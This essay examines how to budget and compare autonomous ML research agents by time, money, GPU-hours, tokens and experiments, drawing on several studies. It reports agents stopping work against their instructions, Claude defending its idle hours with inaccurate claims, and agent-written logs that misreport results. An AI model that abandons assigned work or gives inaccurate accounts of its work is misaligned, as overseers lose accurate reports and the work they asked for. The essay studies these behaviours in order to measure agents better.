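Even recent models sometimes misjudge the time. In another of the tasks, agents had 12 hours to write software that runs a large language model for many users, and were scored on the simulated income it earned. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 four times below its maximum effort setting. All four runs stopped early, after 3.8, 7.2, 9.4 and 10.9 hours, despite instructions to use the full time. The longer a run lasted, the more its software earned. One run of GPT-6.1 Sol misread how much time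 had passed and stopped after 7.5 hours. Differences in design also affected the incomes, and there was only one run at each setting.

On the same task, the effect of parallel work depended on how the agent organised it. When the experimenters required at least five subagent tasks, Opus 5.5's income at high effort rose from 7.31 to 10.32 dollars per GPU-hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 9.70 to 2.09. Opus 5.5 gave each subagent that was writing GPU code its own GPU, so it could test its work. GPT-6.1 Sol kept all GPU work for its main agent, which completed eight full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. These are also single runs, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs. A comparison that credited each agent for its number of subagents, or corrected for that number, would miss this difference.

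What the agent can see partly determines how much of this skill a test measures. Agents in *AutoResearchExam* are shown the remaining time after every submission, so they are less likely to lose track of it than agents that have to work it out. Showing the time is reasonable in a test of research, since human researchers have clocks, but every agent in the comparison should see it in the same form.

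### Provider speed and outages

The main objection to equal time is that it penalizes an agent for delays at its model's provider. Two agents might choose equally good experiments, but if one provider's servers respond half as fast, the agent using them will complete fewer experiments before the deadline.

Provider speed affects equal-time results most when experiments are short. If a slower provider doubled the decision time of the serial agent with one GPU from 2 to 4 minutes, the agent would complete 41 experiments in 9.6 hours instead of 48. If the agent shortened each experiment by spreading it over eight GPUs, the same delay would cut the number completed in 2.6 hours from 48 to 29.

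The usual reply is that users bear these delays too. Someone who uses an agent for a day loses the same four hours to an outage as an experimenter does, and a model that is always slow is less useful for urgent work. This is a good reason to count delays when choosing an agent to use now, but a weaker one when measuring how well a model does research, because a provider can speed up the service by adding servers without changing the model. Different companies can also host the same open-weight model at different speeds.

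The reply is also stronger for a provider's normal speed than for a rare outage. Suppose a four-hour outage at the start, like the one that cost agent B 0.1, affects one run in ten. A regular user would lose 0.01 on average, but a benchmark with a single run would show a loss of either 0.1 or nothing.

Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of provider delays only if the same delay doesn't affect them all. *AutoResearchExam* averages over 29 tasks, and Bespoke Labs describes no correction for provider delays. If all of a model's tasks run on the same day, a single outage at its provider can lower most of the scores. Running many tasks at once may also exceed the provider's rate limits and cause delays that a user with a single agent would not see. Experimenters can reduce both problems by repeating runs on different days and launching fewer at a time.

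## The case for counting only working time

Comparing agents at equal wall-clock time counts every hour that passes, including hours when an agent could not work. When a cluster is full or the program that launches the agent crashes, a wall-clock chart shows a flat stretch that looks like slow thinking or a series of bad ideas. This is a reason to count only working time when measuring research ability, and to stop the clock during such interruptions until the agent can continue.

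Working time should also make results easier to compare between laboratories. Suppose two laboratories run the same agent and it makes the same decisions in both, but one laboratory has a busy cluster. Their wall-clock curves would differ only because of the time spent queueing, and would match once that time was removed.

A run's measured working time depends on which waits the rule excludes. Many long runs consist mostly of waiting, so two reasonable rules can give very different times for the same run.

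### How much of a run is waiting

The four agents in the 104-hour Athanor campaign spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs. Zhou and colleagues count an agent as working when it is reasoning or running a tool, such as a shell command. By that definition, the agents worked about 9% of the time, including 3.6% spent reasoning. The campaign's length therefore depends on which activities count.

| What the clock counts | Hours |
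|---|---|
| Start to finish | 104 |
| Start to finish, added up over four agents | 416 |
| Reasoning and tool use, all four agents | about 37 |
| Reasoning alone, all four agents | 15 |

Little of this waiting was waste, because GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, but the GPUs were computing for only about 75%, because the jobs themselves included some waiting. In reinforcement learning, for example, each training step had to wait for the longest answer in its batch.

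Safdar and Saadeldin similarly estimate that queueing and training took about 90% of their agent's ten weeks, or about 1,510 of 1,680 hours. They give no separate total for queueing, but training used 2,400 GPU-hours and no job used more than two GPUs, so training must have taken at least 1,200 hours. That leaves at most about 310 hours for queueing, less than a fifth of the ten weeks. They also describe the queue as often the largest part of a cycle. That could still be true, because the typical training run took two and a half hours and a few very long ones account for much of the training total.

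The other 10%, which Safdar and Saadeldin attribute to agent activity, comes to 168 hours, or more than an hour for each of the 150 or so jobs. Yet they say an edit took under a minute and most other steps took seconds. Either the 10% is a rough estimate or it includes stalls. Early on, the agent sometimes treated its work as finished once it had submitted a job, and the model provider's usage limits occasionally interrupted long sessions.

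### Which waits to subtract

The time an agent's own experiments take should count, because choosing experiments is a large part of research. In Pakhomov and colleagues' optimizer task, Claude Opus 5.5 spent 19 hours on training runs that would have taken four with a better schedule. Stopping the clock during experiments would hide that mistake. In Athanor, it would reduce each agent's counted time from 104 hours to about nine, and a full training run would appear to take no longer than a short trial.

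Subtracting experiment time would also make the result depend on how an agent launches its experiments. Athanor's agents start jobs in the background and then wait for a message. In Prime Intellect's August study, Kimi K3 wrote a function that starts a training run and returns only when it has finished. By Zhou and colleagues' definition, Kimi would count as working throughout the run because a tool is running, while an Athanor agent with the same job would count as waiting.

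It is reasonable to subtract time in a shared queue when other people's jobs cause the delay, but the time should count when the agent has filled the machines with its own jobs. Subtracting all queue time from Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week study would still leave at least about eight weeks. The right amount to subtract is harder to determine for a parallel agent, since some of its jobs may be running while others wait. An agent can also adapt to a busy cluster, for example by submitting smaller jobs that start sooner, but this would not improve its measured time if all queueing were subtracted. Reserving machines for each agent avoids most of these problems.

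Working time should usually exclude provider delays when the aim is to measure research, but these delays are hard to isolate. A harness can measure only the time between a request and the reply, which includes the delay and the model's reasoning. One way to separate them is to divide the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) by a standard speed. At 50 tokens a second, a reply of 6,000 tokens should take two minutes. If it takes five, the other three minutes are delay.

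An outage may also delay an agent by less time than the outage lasts. Suppose a provider fails for two hours just after an agent launches a 96-minute job. If the agent had nothing else to do while the job ran, it lost only the 24 minutes after the job finished. Subtracting the full two hours would make the run look faster than it would have been with no outage.

How often an agent reaches a usage limit depends partly on how the agent works. Safdar and Saadeldin dealt with their limits by reducing how much the agent had to reread at each turn. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, according to Bakouch, Codex processed 21 billion tokens and Claude Code 2.8 billion, so the same limit would have interrupted Codex far more often. Subtracting those interruptions would hide delays caused by the way Codex works. It is better to arrange for limits high enough that neither agent reaches them.

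The case for subtracting lost time is strongest when the launcher or the computing platform fails, because nothing the agent decides can prevent such failures. Athanor's operators gave back minutes after node outages, but this did not fully compensate the agents. The three outages lasted at most 149 minutes in total, but they also destroyed 23 GPU-hours of unfinished work, which an eight-GPU node would need about 172 minutes to redo. The correction had no effect because the operators closed the campaign at hour 104 of a planned 144, when progress had slowed.

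Time lost to a crash should still count if the agent's own code caused it. Of Athanor's 500 jobs, 26 failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' programs. The cause is not always clear. During its August study, Prime Intellect changed the launcher's restart logic and how it detected that an agent had finished. Prime Intellect attributed most failures to the models because other runs in the same environment were healthy. That evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a launcher fault may affect only one harness.

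Two kinds of waiting remain, and they often occur together: an agent stops by itself, and then nothing happens until a person responds.

### Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiment

The best-documented example comes from Prime Intellect's two-week trial in May 2026, which ran two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on the NanoGPT optimizer track at xhigh effort. The standard recipe needed 3,500 steps at the time, and the best public record was 3,225. Unlike the agents in the August study, these two could read other people's contest submissions.

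Each agent worked from text files containing the rules, the goal, its current plan and a log. The log let a new session continue the work after the old one had filled the model's context, the amount of text it can consider at once. Claude wrote almost all of the first version of these files because Prime Intellect had originally planned to run only Claude. Codex received the same files with no further adaptation.

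The experiment had four stages, each with a revised harness. In the first, the agents searched separately and then wrote down their best directions for each other. The second allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check. The third and fourth continued from earlier results. Prime Intellect added the fourth when human contestants overtook the agents shortly before publication.

The public archive, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, contains 10,428 trainings, of which Codex ran 8,224 and Claude 2,204.

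| Stage | Claude's trainings | Codex's trainings | Claude's best (steps) | Codex's best (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 605 | 2,165 | 3,100 | 3,296, then 3,205 after the exchange |
| New ideas only | 81 | 254 | no improvement | no improvement |
| First continuation | 459 | 2,729 | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Second continuation | 1,059 | 3,076 | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times. It mostly asked what an agent was doing, a job that a monitoring agent later took over. It also enforced the contest's rules, redirected an agent that had spent too long on one method, or restarted an agent. Early on, it told both agents to keep improving on each new record instead of just beating 3,500 steps. This had been in the instructions from the start, but the agents had not followed it. Prime Intellect also raised Codex's subagent limit after the first stage, so even Codex's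 own stages differ in more than their starting point.

Codex kept its job queue full and continued working each time its context was renewed. Claude was idle for about 22 hours, all in the first stage, because it repeatedly decided that it had reached a conclusion and asked for direction. Bakouch, who ran the experiment, recalled that Claude stopped every nine or ten hours and had to be told to continue.

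Before the two-and-a-half-hour stop at hour 47, according to the log, Claude declared its work finished four times between hours 43 and 45 and resumed within four minutes each time. Its instructions were to start a subagent to look for more ideas when it ran out.

Codex was constantly active in that stage and ran more than three times as many trainings as Claude, but it was still 196 steps behind before the exchange. Prime Intellect observed that Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Idle time and experiment quality are separate, and an experimenter can reasonably want to measure either.

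### Claude's defence of its idle hours

When Prime Intellect asked Claude to write about its idle time, Claude denied that it had "wasted 67 hours of compute". It argued that it was waiting for the user to come back, that no GPUs were running in the meantime, and that its experiments made full use of the hardware whenever they ran.

The point about GPUs is a reply to the criticism that computing was wasted, but not to the criticism that Claude failed to keep working. The second criticism is stronger because GPUs were free, so Claude had the hardware to continue. Claude also had no need to wait for the user, since its instructions were to continue without asking.

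Claude was also wrong that there was nothing left to try. After a restart, it discovered Contra-Muon, an optimizer that became part of its 3,100-step recipe and was in both agents' best recipes by the last stage. If the purpose is to test whether an agent can sustain research for days, the hours after it gives up should therefore count.

How many hours to count is less obvious. Claude decided when to stop, but the stop lasted until somebody noticed, and Bakouch said he had no way to monitor the agent. If someone had checked every ten minutes, the two-and-a-half-hour stop would have lasted at most ten minutes, with no change in Claude's behaviour. The number of stops is therefore more informative about the agent than the total hours. In the August study, Prime Intellect sent the goal again when a model got stuck, which makes such delays depend less on a person's schedule.

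Time spent waiting for a person should not count when the experimenter requires the wait, for example if every large job needs approval. It also should not count when an agent correctly reports a problem that only a person can fix, such as a full disk it has no permission to clear. The wait should count if the agent caused it by asking an unnecessary question against its instructions.

An interruption can also help an agent if it reads the latest submissions when it restarts, as the discovery of Contra-Muon shows. In a public contest, subtracting idle hours adds to this advantage, because people keep publishing while the agent is stopped. An agent that has been idle for 20 hours reaches hour 50 of its working time at hour 70 of the contest, and can read submissions published up to then. At the same working time, a rival that never stopped could have read only those published by hour 50.

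### What "agent time" means

Prime Intellect divided several of its May measurements by "active agent hours" so that Codex would not appear to do more of everything simply because it stopped less. Prime Intellect did not define an active hour. The published figures for Claude's idle time in the first stage disagree, which suggests that they use different definitions. Prime Intellect reported that Claude had stopped by itself for about 22 hours, and Bakouch put its idle time at a third of the run. Claude reported 67 idle hours and said it had been active 41% of the time. If the 67 hours are the other 59%, the stage lasted about 114 hours, and 22 hours would be only 19% of it.

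The missing definition also makes the rates hard to interpret. One of Bakouch's slides gives Codex 24.2 hours of training per active hour in the third stage. That means Codex had about 24 training runs going at once on average if active hours include waiting for jobs, and fewer if they don't. The difference can be large. Athanor's jobs occupied the equivalent of about 386 node-hours during about 37 hours of agent work, or more than ten node-hours per working hour, although each agent had only one node.

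The August study's chart has an axis labelled "Agent time (days)", and the article puts "agent-hours" in quotation marks, but neither the article nor Prime Intellect's leaderboard defines either term. Some details suggest that agent time is close to wall-clock time. The article says that Prime Intellect compared runs after about 24 hours, and elsewhere gives the spread between runs at 24 agent-hours, apparently meaning the same moment. The longest run on the leaderboard lasted 8.7 days, while the article describes runs of up to eight days. If Prime Intellect had subtracted much waiting, the leaderboard's figure should be the smaller one. These are only hints, since the article may have rounded. A reader cannot tell whether a stall, a restart or a provider outage moves a model's curve to the right.

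### Choosing the rule and publishing the log

The choice of which time to subtract can favour one agent. In the first stage of the May experiment, subtracting the time after an agent stopped on its own would help Claude far more than Codex. Subtracting the time lost when the cluster reclaimed machines would probably help Codex more, because Claude used idle nodes less and so had fewer jobs to lose. An experimenter who had already seen the results could defend either rule, and could choose the one that made their preferred agent win.

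Even a simple time limit works only if everyone follows it. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Its *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the organisers asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit their scores with the correct timeouts, and restored the agent to the leaderboard after they did. OB-1 returned to first place, so the wrong limits had not decided the ranking, but nobody could have known that without the new runs. A rule with six categories of waiting leaves developers much more room to apply it differently than a single time limit does.

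Supporters of working time can reply that experimenters should publish both clocks, together with the log that connects them. When the agents rank the same on both clocks, the choice of rule affects only the size of the gap. This happened in the first stage of the May experiment, where Claude was well ahead before the exchange even with its idle hours included. When the order changes, readers can see which waits changed it and judge whether those should count. Neither clock removes the benefit Claude got from its restart, so the log has to include interventions as well as pauses.

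Prime Intellect's archive provides much of this. It contains the agents' event logs, their plans, and the code and training log for nearly every experiment. The summary data give each experiment's training time but not its start time, so reconstructing when experiments overlapped requires the detailed logs.

The agents wrote the event logs themselves, and their accounts are not always accurate. Claude told Prime Intellect that Codex had not repeated any of its results on several random seeds in the second stage, then withdrew the claim when challenged. A Claude agent that monitored the experiment reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. In Athanor, the software that runs the jobs keeps the record instead. It logs each request before starting the job and each later change in the job's status, so an outsider can work out when experiments were queued,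 running or finished without relying on the agent's account.

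## The case for equal money, computing, tokens or experiments

Neither wall-clock time nor working time shows how many machines a run had. In the earlier example, the same 48 experiments took 9.6 hours on one GPU and 1.6 hours on eight, although both agents used 8 GPU-hours. Because a team can finish sooner by paying for more GPUs, some researchers argue that runs should cost the same, however long they take.

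*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, applies the argument to leaderboards. An agent that makes ten times as many model calls, or a hundred attempts at once, may rank higher only because it spent more. Unless the budgets are known and equal, a reader cannot tell whether the method or the spending produced the result. *DeltaSelect* (2026) credits an earlier paper, *AI Agents That Matter*, with showing that repeated attempts can distort comparisons between agent designs. A simple agent given five tries may beat an elaborate agent given one.

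Giving every agent the same hours on the same hardware equalizes the GPU-hours reserved, but not the spending on the model. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched the highest score and took almost the same time as GPT-6 Astra, but it cost $0.11 per task, compared with $0.71 for GPT-6 Astra.

Supporters of giving each agent equal resources still have to choose which resource to equalise. Two runs that cost the same rarely use the same number of GPU-hours, tokens or experiments, and an agent can use less of any one resource by using more of another.

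### Dollars

Dollars have the advantage of combining model use and GPU time in one total. Zhou and colleagues priced the GPUs in their Athanor campaign at $3.49 an hour, the median rental price across 41 cloud providers. At that price, the campaign cost about $11,800, of which the agents' model use made up 9%. A comparison that counted only payments to model providers would have missed the other 91%.

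An agent can also plan around a dollar budget. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing research agents, charges every service to one account. The agent sees what each call costs and can check its balance at any time. When the money runs out, any training in progress stops, so the agent has to decide how much to spend on generating data, training and evaluation. Supporters of equal time make the same argument about planning hours.

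The easiest way to make a run look cheap is to choose favourable prices. A company testing its own model could count what the model costs to run instead of what customers pay, and a laboratory with a long-term contract pays less for a GPU than one renting by the hour. An experimenter can also leave out the cost of failed runs. If the published curve is the best of three runs, the budget should include all three.

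List prices are a poor guide to what a run will cost. *Switchcraft* (2026) compared Qwen-3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano, two small models with the same list price per input token. Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower price per output token, but it cost 29% more per query because it split its input into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer answers.

Even when agents' costs are known exactly, the difference in their performance can be uncertain. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compared software agents on the same 48 tasks. The top-ranked agent cost $170.78, and a rival that cost $34.16 was 14.6 percentage points less accurate, but with so few tasks even that gap was not statistically significant. Research agents usually have far fewer runs than this, so their cost figures will often be much more precise than their rankings.

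### GPU-hours

GPU-hours do not change with rental prices, and they measure the resource that experiments mainly use. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave every model 40 hours of busy time on one H100 for each of eight machine-learning research problems. The model under test only designed and interpreted experiments, while a second agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Human experts worked under the same limits.

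The main score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed,

with both measured at the same test score. Two runs rarely finish level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run and charge that run its whole budget. If the expert finishes with a score that the model had already reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

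These runs were equal in GPU-hours, but Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that its results could improve substantially if the experimenters spent as much on the agent as on the people. The GPU-hour limit has the opposite effect in comparisons between models, because tokens did not count toward it. A model could reason for any length of time before each experiment, up to an overall limit of 120 hours.

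An agent can save GPU-hours by reasoning more, moving work to CPUs, or using more of the GPU's capacity at once. *TasteVal*'s meter runs whenever the GPU shows any activity, so an hour using a tenth of the chip counts the same as an hour using all of it. An hour on an H200 is also not the same amount of computing as an hour on an H100.

Runs with equal GPU-hours can also differ in parallelism. Forty hours on one GPU and one hour on forty GPUs are the same budget, but the first allows many more rounds of learning from results. For this reason, Jaffe and Sherburn limited each run to one experiment at a time. They interpret a multiplier of 2 as reaching a score in half the time on the same hardware, not as reaching it with half the hardware.

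A limit on GPU-hours makes the allowance equal, but agents may use very different shares of it. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained language models with up to 1,000 GPU-hours each. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 used almost their whole allowance, yet human raters scored the model Gemini trained higher than either of theirs. Across the ten agents, the correlation between GPU-hours used and human rating was −0.21, which is weak for so small a group. Low use of GPU-hours therefore does not explain the low ratings, but a comparison between different agents cannot show what Gemini would have achieved with another 900 hours.

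### Tokens

Token counts measure how much text a model reads and writes, including its reasoning. A token limit is a natural choice when experiments are cheap and reasoning is the main expense. But a total combines tokens with very different prices.

Providers temporarily store, or cache, text that a model has already processed, and charge less when the model reads it again. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which ran language models on a large set of text tasks, cached input cost a tenth of the normal input price, and reasoning cost as much per token as written output. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, cached input made up 55% of the tokens but less than 4% of the bill, while reasoning and output together made up 21% of the tokens and 81% of the bill.

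Research agents reread their own history at every turn, so cached text can make up nearly all of their input. Athanor's agents read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache and added only 29.8 million new ones, so a limit on total tokens would have applied almost entirely to rereading.

One agent can use more input tokens than another but fewer output tokens. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared its authors' own system, also called AIM, with several others, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task to speed up attention, a central operation in language models, AIM used 90.1 million input tokens and 2.25 million output tokens, while a version of a system called AIRA used 0.9 million and 3.17 million. At the prices in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, AIRA's run would cost about $40. AIM's would cost $45 if all its input came from the cache and $207 if none did.

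A token limit favours expensive models because it counts all tokens equally, whatever their price. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) identified the models with the best accuracy at a given budget. Claude Opus 4.1 was among them on three of eight benchmarks when the budget was in tokens, but on only one when it was in dollars.

### Experiments and steps

*Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026) defines the budget as whichever resource most limits the research. This is the number of tests when each one needs a laboratory, a prototype or a long simulation. When tests need few resources, it may be the number of search steps or the computation the model uses. Yang and Cao count tests in their own study because this shows how much information a search gains from each trial, regardless of machine speed.

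An agent can get around a limit on experiments by putting more into each one. It can write a single script that tries 20 settings and returns the best, or run a few long trainings instead of many short ones. The experimenter therefore has to fix what one experiment may contain. It also helps to count every attempt against the budget. In the study of AIM, an execution used up part of the budget even if the system's auditor later rejected the result as cheating or irrelevant to the task.

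Allowing each agent the same number of experiments favours serial agents, the opposite of the bias created by equal hours. Waiting does not count against the limit, so an agent with no deadline would do best to run its experiments one at a time and use each result to help choose the next. Yang and Cao's software keeps up to 32 jobs in progress, which shortens the run without changing the number of tests, but some tests are then chosen with less feedback from earlier ones.

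Some experimenters limit steps instead. Steps here are entries in the agent's log, not training steps as in the optimizer speedrun. Step counts are hard to compare because harnesses divide the work differently. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-up papers to 15 scientific papers, mostly in their native harnesses and with no time limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran longest (median 19.5 hours) but recorded the fewest steps (median 261). Kimi K3's median was 4,409 steps. A limit of 1,000 steps would have let a typical DeepSeek run finish but stopped a typical Kimi run less than a quarter of the way through its steps.

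Lee and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how the harnesses count steps, and advise caution in comparing step counts between agents. Using the same harness for every agent would remove that problem, but an agent could still put ten commands into one step.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that puts agents and people on the same dollar scale. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a human who spends the same amount. If *A*(*x*) is the agent's improvement after spending *x* dollars and *H*(*x*) is the human's, the horizon is the value of *x* at which

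*A*(*x*) = *H*(*x*).

This is the budget above which a human becomes a better choice than the agent. The measure assumes that the agent starts faster and then slows down more than people do, as METR's earlier benchmark RE-Bench also showed. If an agent stayed ahead at every budget, the curves would never cross and it would have no horizon.

METR tested the idea on the original NanoGPT speedrun, where training time is the score, rather than on Prime Intellect's optimizer task. Six models started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and GPU time combined. The harness prompted agents to continue when they declared themselves finished too early.

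To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours for a total gain of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion, then corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% or slightly less. Using a rate of $150 an hour, METR rounded the human cost to $2,500 per 1%, which gives *H*(*x*) = *x*/2,500 percent.

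The human estimate leaves out GPU costs, while experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. This omission favours the humans only slightly. The two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for their combined 25 records, or around $280 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour per record.

The horizons were $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, whose apparent progress was noise. With its full budget, Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 of human labour should have gained 4%. Some of the agents' changes were too narrowly tuned to be useful. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's was good enough to accept.

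METR describes its harness as probably inefficient, since agents with 32 GPUs ran many experiments they may not have needed. But cheaper experiments alone would not have changed the result much. If Opus 4.8 had made the same 1.5% gain at no cost, its horizon would still have been only about $3,750, because that is what people would charge for the same gain. It would have needed to find further improvements to get a much longer horizon.

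The horizon is far more sensitive to the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The lowest assumed cost puts the crossing near the start of the run, where each model had gained less than 0.2% and GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead. The highest puts the horizon above the $10,000 spending limit for each agent, so it relies on extending Opus 4.8's curve beyond the data. METR considers the human cost highly uncertain, so the horizon is a rough guide to whether agents can replace people. Comparing two agents does not require a human cost, because their curves can be compared at equal spending.

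The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test did not include newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The test also covered only agents working alone, although most researchers use agents as assistants.

These runs also show that agents can spend different amounts of money in the same time. In an earlier version, agents had one node and no tools for running experiments in the background. METR noticed informally that parallel, asynchronous tools reduced waiting and let agents spend money on model calls about twice as fast. The experiments also seemed slightly more ambitious. The new tools would look like a large improvement on a chart of performance against hours, even if agents achieved no more per dollar and a chart against dollars showed no improvement.

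### The whole curve against spending

Whatever the unit, a comparison at a single budget can mislead in the same way as a comparison at a single deadline. Yang and Cao therefore argue for judging the whole curve. If *R*(*n*) is the best reward after *n* tests and the budget is *N* tests, their measure of efficiency is

average reward = (*R*(1) + *R*(2) + … + *R*(*N*)) / *N*.

This average is similar to Bespoke Labs' area under the curve, but it is taken over tests instead of hours. Yang and Cao recommend reporting it together with the final reward, *R*(*N*). Dividing the average by the final reward gives a separate measure of speed, which equals 1 if the first test was the best.

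One study compared four ways of organising a search on 12 programming tasks, such as making a sorting or encryption program faster. One method repeatedly improved separate candidates, another kept only the current leaders, a third searched a tree, and the fourth evolved a population. Every method used the same model and had 500 tests per run, with three runs per task.

No method was the most efficient on every task, and the most efficient method did not always produce the best final result. On the encryption task, improving separate candidates eventually produced the fastest program, but keeping only the leading candidates produced good programs sooner. A buyer who can afford 50 tests might reasonably choose a different method from one who can afford 500.

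*TasteVal* shows a similar split between efficiency and final results. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The models have become much more efficient at reaching an expert's result without getting much further beyond it. The two trends therefore give very different impressions of how fast research agents are improving.

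Results for AIM depend on both the unit and the target. AIM groups research ideas by theme, ranks the groups, and sends several ideas at a time to separate agents that write and test code. Choi and colleagues compared it with other systems on ten tasks, limiting both executions and hours to 300 executions and six hours on five tasks, and 60 executions and 12 or 24 hours on the other five. Systems that could work in parallel had up to five workers.

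AIM did very well when measured by elapsed time. On the attention task, it reached its best score of 90.5 after 3.3 hours. ScientistOne, the strongest rival overall, took 3.5 hours to reach its best of 86.2, a score AIM had passed up to 3.1 times sooner. But AIM generally needed more executions than its rivals to reach its best score. Choi and colleagues suspect this is because it tries many different directions at first.

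However, the two findings use different targets. The time comparison measures when AIM matched ScientistOne, whereas the execution comparison counts executions until each system reached its own best score, which was usually higher for AIM. AIM may have needed the extra executions to reach that higher score. Choi and colleagues did use a common target for tokens. AIM usually used more tokens over a whole run, but on nine of the ten tasks it needed fewer than ScientistOne to reach ScientistOne's best score. A fair statement of efficiency should therefore specify the target result as well as the resource being measured.

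### Prices, sizes and lateness

One objection to dollar budgets is that prices change. Suppose agent A spends $8,000 on GPUs and $2,000 on model calls, while agent B does the reverse. Both runs cost $10,000. If GPU prices halve, A's run costs $6,000 and B's costs $9,000, so the budgets are no longer equal. Even at fixed prices, a method that costs little in payments to model providers may use a lot of energy, as *Autonomous Research Agents* notes.

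If a report publishes prices together with GPU-hours by type of chip and separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens, anyone can recalculate the cost later. But repricing cannot show what the agent would have done under the new prices. An agent that could see its balance might have run more experiments if GPUs had been cheaper.

Experiments also differ in size. If a five-minute training run and a six-day run each count as one experiment, an agent could look efficient by always choosing the longer one. Fixing the size solves this where the task allows it, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, where every training run lasts five minutes. On open-ended tasks, a fixed size would prevent the agent from deciding whether to begin with a small trial, which is part of doing research. GPU-hours are a better unit for those tasks because each experiment then counts in proportion to the computing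 it uses.

The most serious objection is that a cheap answer may come too late. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran one experiment at a time and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. At Athanor's price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, that is about $8,400, less than the limit for one of METR's runs. But METR's agents had to finish in five days, and Safdar and Saadeldin's took ten weeks. A comparison based only on money would treat these as similar amounts of research effort, even though the difference in time would matter to a team with a deadline.

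Long runs can also need human supervision, which GPU and token prices don't include. During active phases, a person spent one to two hours a day watching Safdar and Saadeldin's agent and restarting it when necessary. If those phases filled all ten weeks, the supervision took 70 to 140 hours. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed, it would have cost $10,500 to $21,000, more than the GPUs.

Supporters of equal spending can account for time by adding a deadline, as METR, Choi and colleagues, and Jaffe and Sherburn all did. They can also include supervision in the cost or put a price on each day of delay. With any of these methods, readers can see how time is counted and change it.

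Limiting several resources at once raises the question of how to trade one against another. *EverMine* (2026), which tests agents on financial research, sets a joint budget that includes model cost, processor time, output tokens and submissions. It treats these as kinds of effort that cannot replace one another, so it sets no exchange rates between them and reports results against each resource separately. This avoids arbitrary prices, but there may be no overall winner if one agent makes better use of money and another makes better use of experiments. METR would face the same choice if it extended its horizon to calendar time or to the number of tests. It would have to convert the other resources into dollars or fix a budget for each.

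## Whether parallel work only saves time or changes the research

The choice between equal hours and equal spending depends partly on whether parallel work changes the research or only saves time. If it only saves time, an agent that runs eight experiments at once does the same research as a serial agent and finishes sooner. Readers could then correct for the number of experiments run at once, or compare the two agents by GPU-hours and ignore elapsed time. If working in parallel changes which experiments an agent tries, serial and parallel runs are different research methods, and no correction can convert one's result into the other's.

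An agent that launches experiments in batches loses some feedback between experiments, which could make its research worse. Batching could also improve the research, because the agent can compare many variants at once and depends less on its first idea. The best test is to give a serial and a parallel version of the same agent the same total computing and compare what they find. Most published comparisons instead give the more parallel system extra GPUs, agents or model calls, so it may do better only because it did more research.

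### SkyPilot's 16-GPU run

SkyPilot claims that running experiments in parallel both saved time and changed the research in its autoresearch test. The account is first-hand, but SkyPilot makes the software that the test promotes. In eight hours with 16 GPUs, Claude Code submitted about 910 experiments and got valid results from about 700. It reduced the small model's validation loss from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte, for under $300 in total.

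The parallel run on 16 GPUs was nine times as fast as a simulated serial run of about 72 hours, an efficiency of 9/16, or 56%. It reserved 128 GPU-hours, compared with 72 for the serial run, so the serial agent would have done better at equal GPU-hours. *AutoScientists* reports a similar loss of efficiency on the same task, where four GPUs cut the time per experiment by a factor of only 2.18, an efficiency of 55%, because the agents' reasoning took as long as before.

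However, the 72-hour figure matches a simple calculation. Eight hours at 90 experiments an hour is 720 experiments, which would take 72 hours at ten an hour. This calculation assumes that a serial agent would run the same experiments. A real serial agent might reach 0.974 after 300 experiments, or never, and a simulated baseline cannot show which.

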